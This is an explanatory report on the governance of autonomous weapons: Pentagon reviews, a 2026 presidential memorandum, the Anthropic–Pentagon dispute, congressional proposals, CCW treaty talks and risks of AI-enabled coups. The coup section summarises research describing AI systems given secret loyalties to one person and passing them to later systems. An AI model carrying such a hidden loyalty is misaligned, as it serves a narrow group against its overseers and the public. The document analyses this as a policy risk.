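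The table shows who holds the main powers in the United States.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to develop an autonomous weapon | The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Whether to field it | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Whether to skip those reviews in an emergency | The deputy secretary of defense |
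| Whether an uncrewed weapon is ready for mass production | The Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems |
| What the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, on President Trump's orders |
| When and against whom to use force | The president, the defense secretary and the commanders under them |
| What American law requires | Congress and the president |
| Who holds arming keys for attack drones | No public rule |

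All these people except the members of Congress work for the president, who can replace them. Requiring three signatures helps catch mistakes, because each office examines the weapon for different reasons, but it is weak protection against a bad order from the president.

### The Pentagon's review

Directive 3000.09 requires senior Department of Defense officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, they verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they verify that tests were realistic and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior reviews, but the invented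 drones would need both because they search for targets.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Retraining the target recogniser on snow-covered tanks probably would not require one, while adding supply trucks to the target list probably would. Many updates fall in between. The armed service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review and can ask a working group of officials for advice. The service therefore makes the first judgement about whether an update needs a review, even when it wants the update quickly.

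Smaller changes still require tests to show that critical safety features work. A change to how a weapon moves between operating states, such as the invented drone's four permission states, may require new operational tests of the whole system. The Pentagon's operational testing office directs this work, and the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

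The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. Just Security notes that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. That vagueness is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile interceptors and attack drones, but officials could use it to approve a much more independent weapon without changing the directive.

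### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered Hegseth on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so outsiders may not see every rule that applies.

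Opinions differ on how much the update will change. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, said he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, the founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in the article that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Senator Ruben Gallego worries that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

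A Pentagon official responded to such concerns that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If this means that a person approves each strike, that is a practice the directive doesn't require, so it could end without any change to the text.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises this as a ban on doing any of these things without prior approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a fielded model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military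 was using it.

There is a good case for this rule once drones are in the air. Ukrainian crews recently lost missions when SpaceX's satellite service imposed new speed restrictions, and a commander can't rely on software that a company might switch off during an attack. But a supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw. If the invented force's supplier found that its recogniser mistook ambulances for troop carriers, it would need the government's permission to fix the drones. The government could reduce this danger by naming an official who must answer such requests within hours.

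### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The supplier clause arose from a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial large language model the government authorised for classified networks. The company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In February 2026, according to Breaking Defense, it also raised questions about reports that the military had used Claude in planning attacks on Venezuela and Iran. The administration called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to cancel all its federal contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits.

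Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. In an interview with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said the company accepted that such weapons could make sense but thought its own technology was not ready for them. He agreed that it was not ready, but thought the argument was needless because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for weapons that ran on large language models.

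The government argues that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a tool within the law. The Pentagon says the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Officials also had a practical reason to worry, because Anthropic had been the only supplier of AI models for classified work. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, thinks the memorandum is largely meant to avoid such dependence in future.

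The government's argument justifies a ban on remote off switches better than it justifies punishing companies that set terms before a sale. A military that knows a supplier's terms in advance can buy elsewhere, and such terms don't disable a drone in mid-flight. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers.

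Some people hoped to settle the matter by keeping Claude in data centres and off the weapons. Horowitz has some sympathy with this distinction, because a drone that has lost its link cannot consult a model in a data centre. The restriction would therefore stop the model from choosing the invented drone's target in a jammed area. But the model could still propose the box, the hours and the list of targets, which matter at least as much. Horowitz worries more about senior leaders trusting AI advice too readily than about a rogue drone swarm.

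As of June 2026, both lawsuits were unresolved, and the National Security Agency was reportedly still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Shanahan thought that if the government lost in court, it might cite the new memorandum and try to cancel the contracts again. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to succeed. The wording of new contracts may matter more than either lawsuit, since the law firm Crowell expects the policy to reach suppliers that way (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

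### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress could make some of the Pentagon's rules much harder to change by putting them into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the senior review into law and require the following:

- Operators can supervise autonomous weapons and stop them.
- The weapons keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.
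- The Pentagon maintains a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No AI makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS found it does not detail what that judgment would look like.

The invented force could only partly meet the requirement for records, because a drone without a link destroys its records when it strikes. The requirement for supervision would be more difficult, because someone would have to decide whether a drone still counts as supervised if it cannot receive its operator's signals but stops attacking after 30 minutes without contact. If it did not, the law would in effect ban attacks by such drones wherever the enemy could jam them.

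None of this was law in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill. Congress may also find it harder to learn how well existing rules work. Crowell reports that on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

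Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command with power over these weapons. A memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 to nominate its first commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's planners, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth and must discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The Senate committee also wants a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the disagreement may be more about the command's powers than whether it should exist.

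Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Officers who use the drones would then have much more influence over what the factories build and how quickly engineers change it, which should shorten the wait for a fix. It could also weaken a useful separation, because the people under pressure to win a battle would have more say over the limits on the next batch. The directive's senior reviewers would still be outside the command, unless the revised text changes their role.

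### The Geneva conference

American rules do not bind other countries. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A clear majority of those taking part backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account sympathetic to a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The group's worldwide count of supporters is higher, at 130, with only about a dozen states opposed, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

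Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations.

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty spent the final night weakening their own text to win over Russia and the United States. They changed a planned "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

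The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until it has been drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. The record favours the Red Cross's view, because the previous review conference, in 2021, also told the experts to "elaborate" proposals by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, and five years later there is still no treaty.

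Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would have plenty of votes. A UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

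### For and against a binding treaty

Existing law leaves open whether a person must evaluate each target or only ensure that the results are lawful. A treaty could settle this, and the invented force's commander would then know before launch whether her order was legal. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A treaty with these bans could still allow a supervised gun that shoots down missiles, and perhaps drones that attack tanks where there are no civilians.

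Treaties are also harder to abandon than policies. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the Pentagon's reviews in a day. A state must give a year's notice to leave the CCW, and the hypothetical factory would build 365,000 drones in that time. If the state is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over.

Opponents reply that the important rules already exist. As Horowitz points out, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm whether they use "a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile, or an autonomous weapon system". These duties are general, though, and give an engineer little guidance on how large an area a drone may search or for how long.

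Horowitz also argues that a machine may be more accurate than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette", in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but a weaker one against limits on targets, areas and times, which would still allow accurate weapons. It also depends on evidence that machines are more accurate, and no public trial has compared drones that choose their own targets with human crews in similar conditions.

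The hardest objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that a rival could cheat by turning a supervised drone into an autonomous one with a software update. States also sometimes abandon limits that a dangerous neighbour doesn't share. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine-ban treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably affect what its members design, buy and export in peacetime more than how they fight a war for survival. That would still be valuable, since engineers decide most of a drone's limits long before a war.

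### Fewer people who can refuse

A government can also turn its weapons on its own citizens, and has traditionally needed many people to help. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But when a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him and the army carried out the crackdown.

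Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, a small group no longer needs their consent. The three researchers describe several ways this could happen:

- A head of government or a general replaces people with AI systems that obey him personally.
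- Someone who builds or updates the AI gives it a secret loyalty, which it may pass on to later systems that it helps to build.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The fewer people an attack requires, the more easily a leader can find enough who will obey. With today's crews, launching one day's output of the invented force at once would take at least 3,000 people. With AI pilots, it might take ten operators and three key holders. Suppose one person in 20 would obey an order to attack a peaceful protest. To find 3,000 who would obey, a leader would have to search among about 60,000 people, and someone would almost certainly expose the plot. To find 13, he would have to search among about 260.

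Horowitz told Schneider that if leaders ignore the law, the problem lies with the Pentagon, not with AI. But automation makes the problem worse, because far fewer people are in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

There is good reason to doubt that a force like the invented one could hold power for long by itself, since drones cannot staff a ministry, collect taxes or persuade a judge. The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* is also mostly about AI more capable than that in today's drones. But plotters may need to stay ahead for only a few days, while officials and other army units wait to see who wins.

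Automation could also prevent some coups. Soldiers have overthrown many governments, but a colonel who seized a depot of locked drones could not arm them without tokens from headquarters. The arming lock therefore moves the danger from the officers who hold the weapons to the few people who hold the keys. This might benefit a country with a history of mutinies but could badly harm one whose president wants to stay in office illegally.

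Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to let outside experts check their AI systems for secret loyalties, and to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. They want governments to require that military AI follow the law, and to prevent any small group from controlling too much of it. They would also give several institutions access to the most capable systems.

Refusal is the hardest of these remedies to build into a weapon. In a coup, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and an AI would have to choose between them. A mistaken refusal during an invasion could also get many people killed. Refusal also goes against American policy, since NSPM-11 calls for AI that respects the chain of command.

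A simpler option would be a fixed limit, with locks that prevent the invented force's drones from arming anywhere inside its own country. But the active shield that would reassure a neighbour has the opposite limit, since its drones arm only at home. Applying both limits would disarm the drones on both sides of the border. The country would have to choose between reassuring its neighbours and reassuring its citizens, or let someone outside the chain of command unlock the drones for use at home.

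### Dividing the keys among institutions

Parliament could be that outsider. Headquarters alone would sign tokens for missions abroad, but the lock would accept a token for the home territory only if a parliamentary committee had also signed it. A president who could choose every key holder in the armed forces would have much more trouble choosing the opposition's members of that committee.

Requiring the committee's approval would work best for broad permissions that change rarely. In an invasion, the committee could approve the use of drones in three border provinces for 30 days and leave each mission to the commanders. It could not sensibly judge 500 strikes in ten minutes. The committee would need members in several cities, so that neither a missile nor a group of plotters could stop it from acting. If some members were killed or captured, the lock would need to accept the signatures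 of the rest. Even so, soldiers could force members to sign at gunpoint.

Dividing control in this way has little precedent. The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without asking Congress or a court, and permissive action links keep everyone below him from using the weapons without his authorization. The government has had decades to work out a procedure for sharing control of a few thousand nuclear weapons, and it has refused to share it. It may be no more willing to share control of cheap drones that it uses every day.

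A divided key also fails if one person controls the lock's software updates or the factory. Whoever can sign new software for the lock can remove the need for the second signature, and whoever runs the factory can install a different public key. Parliament would need its own inspectors at the factory and a veto over changes to the lock, though not over every new version of the target recogniser. Without these safeguards, a president could leave the committee's key untouched and have the factory build drones that do not need parliament's signature, and these would make up most of the force in about a week.
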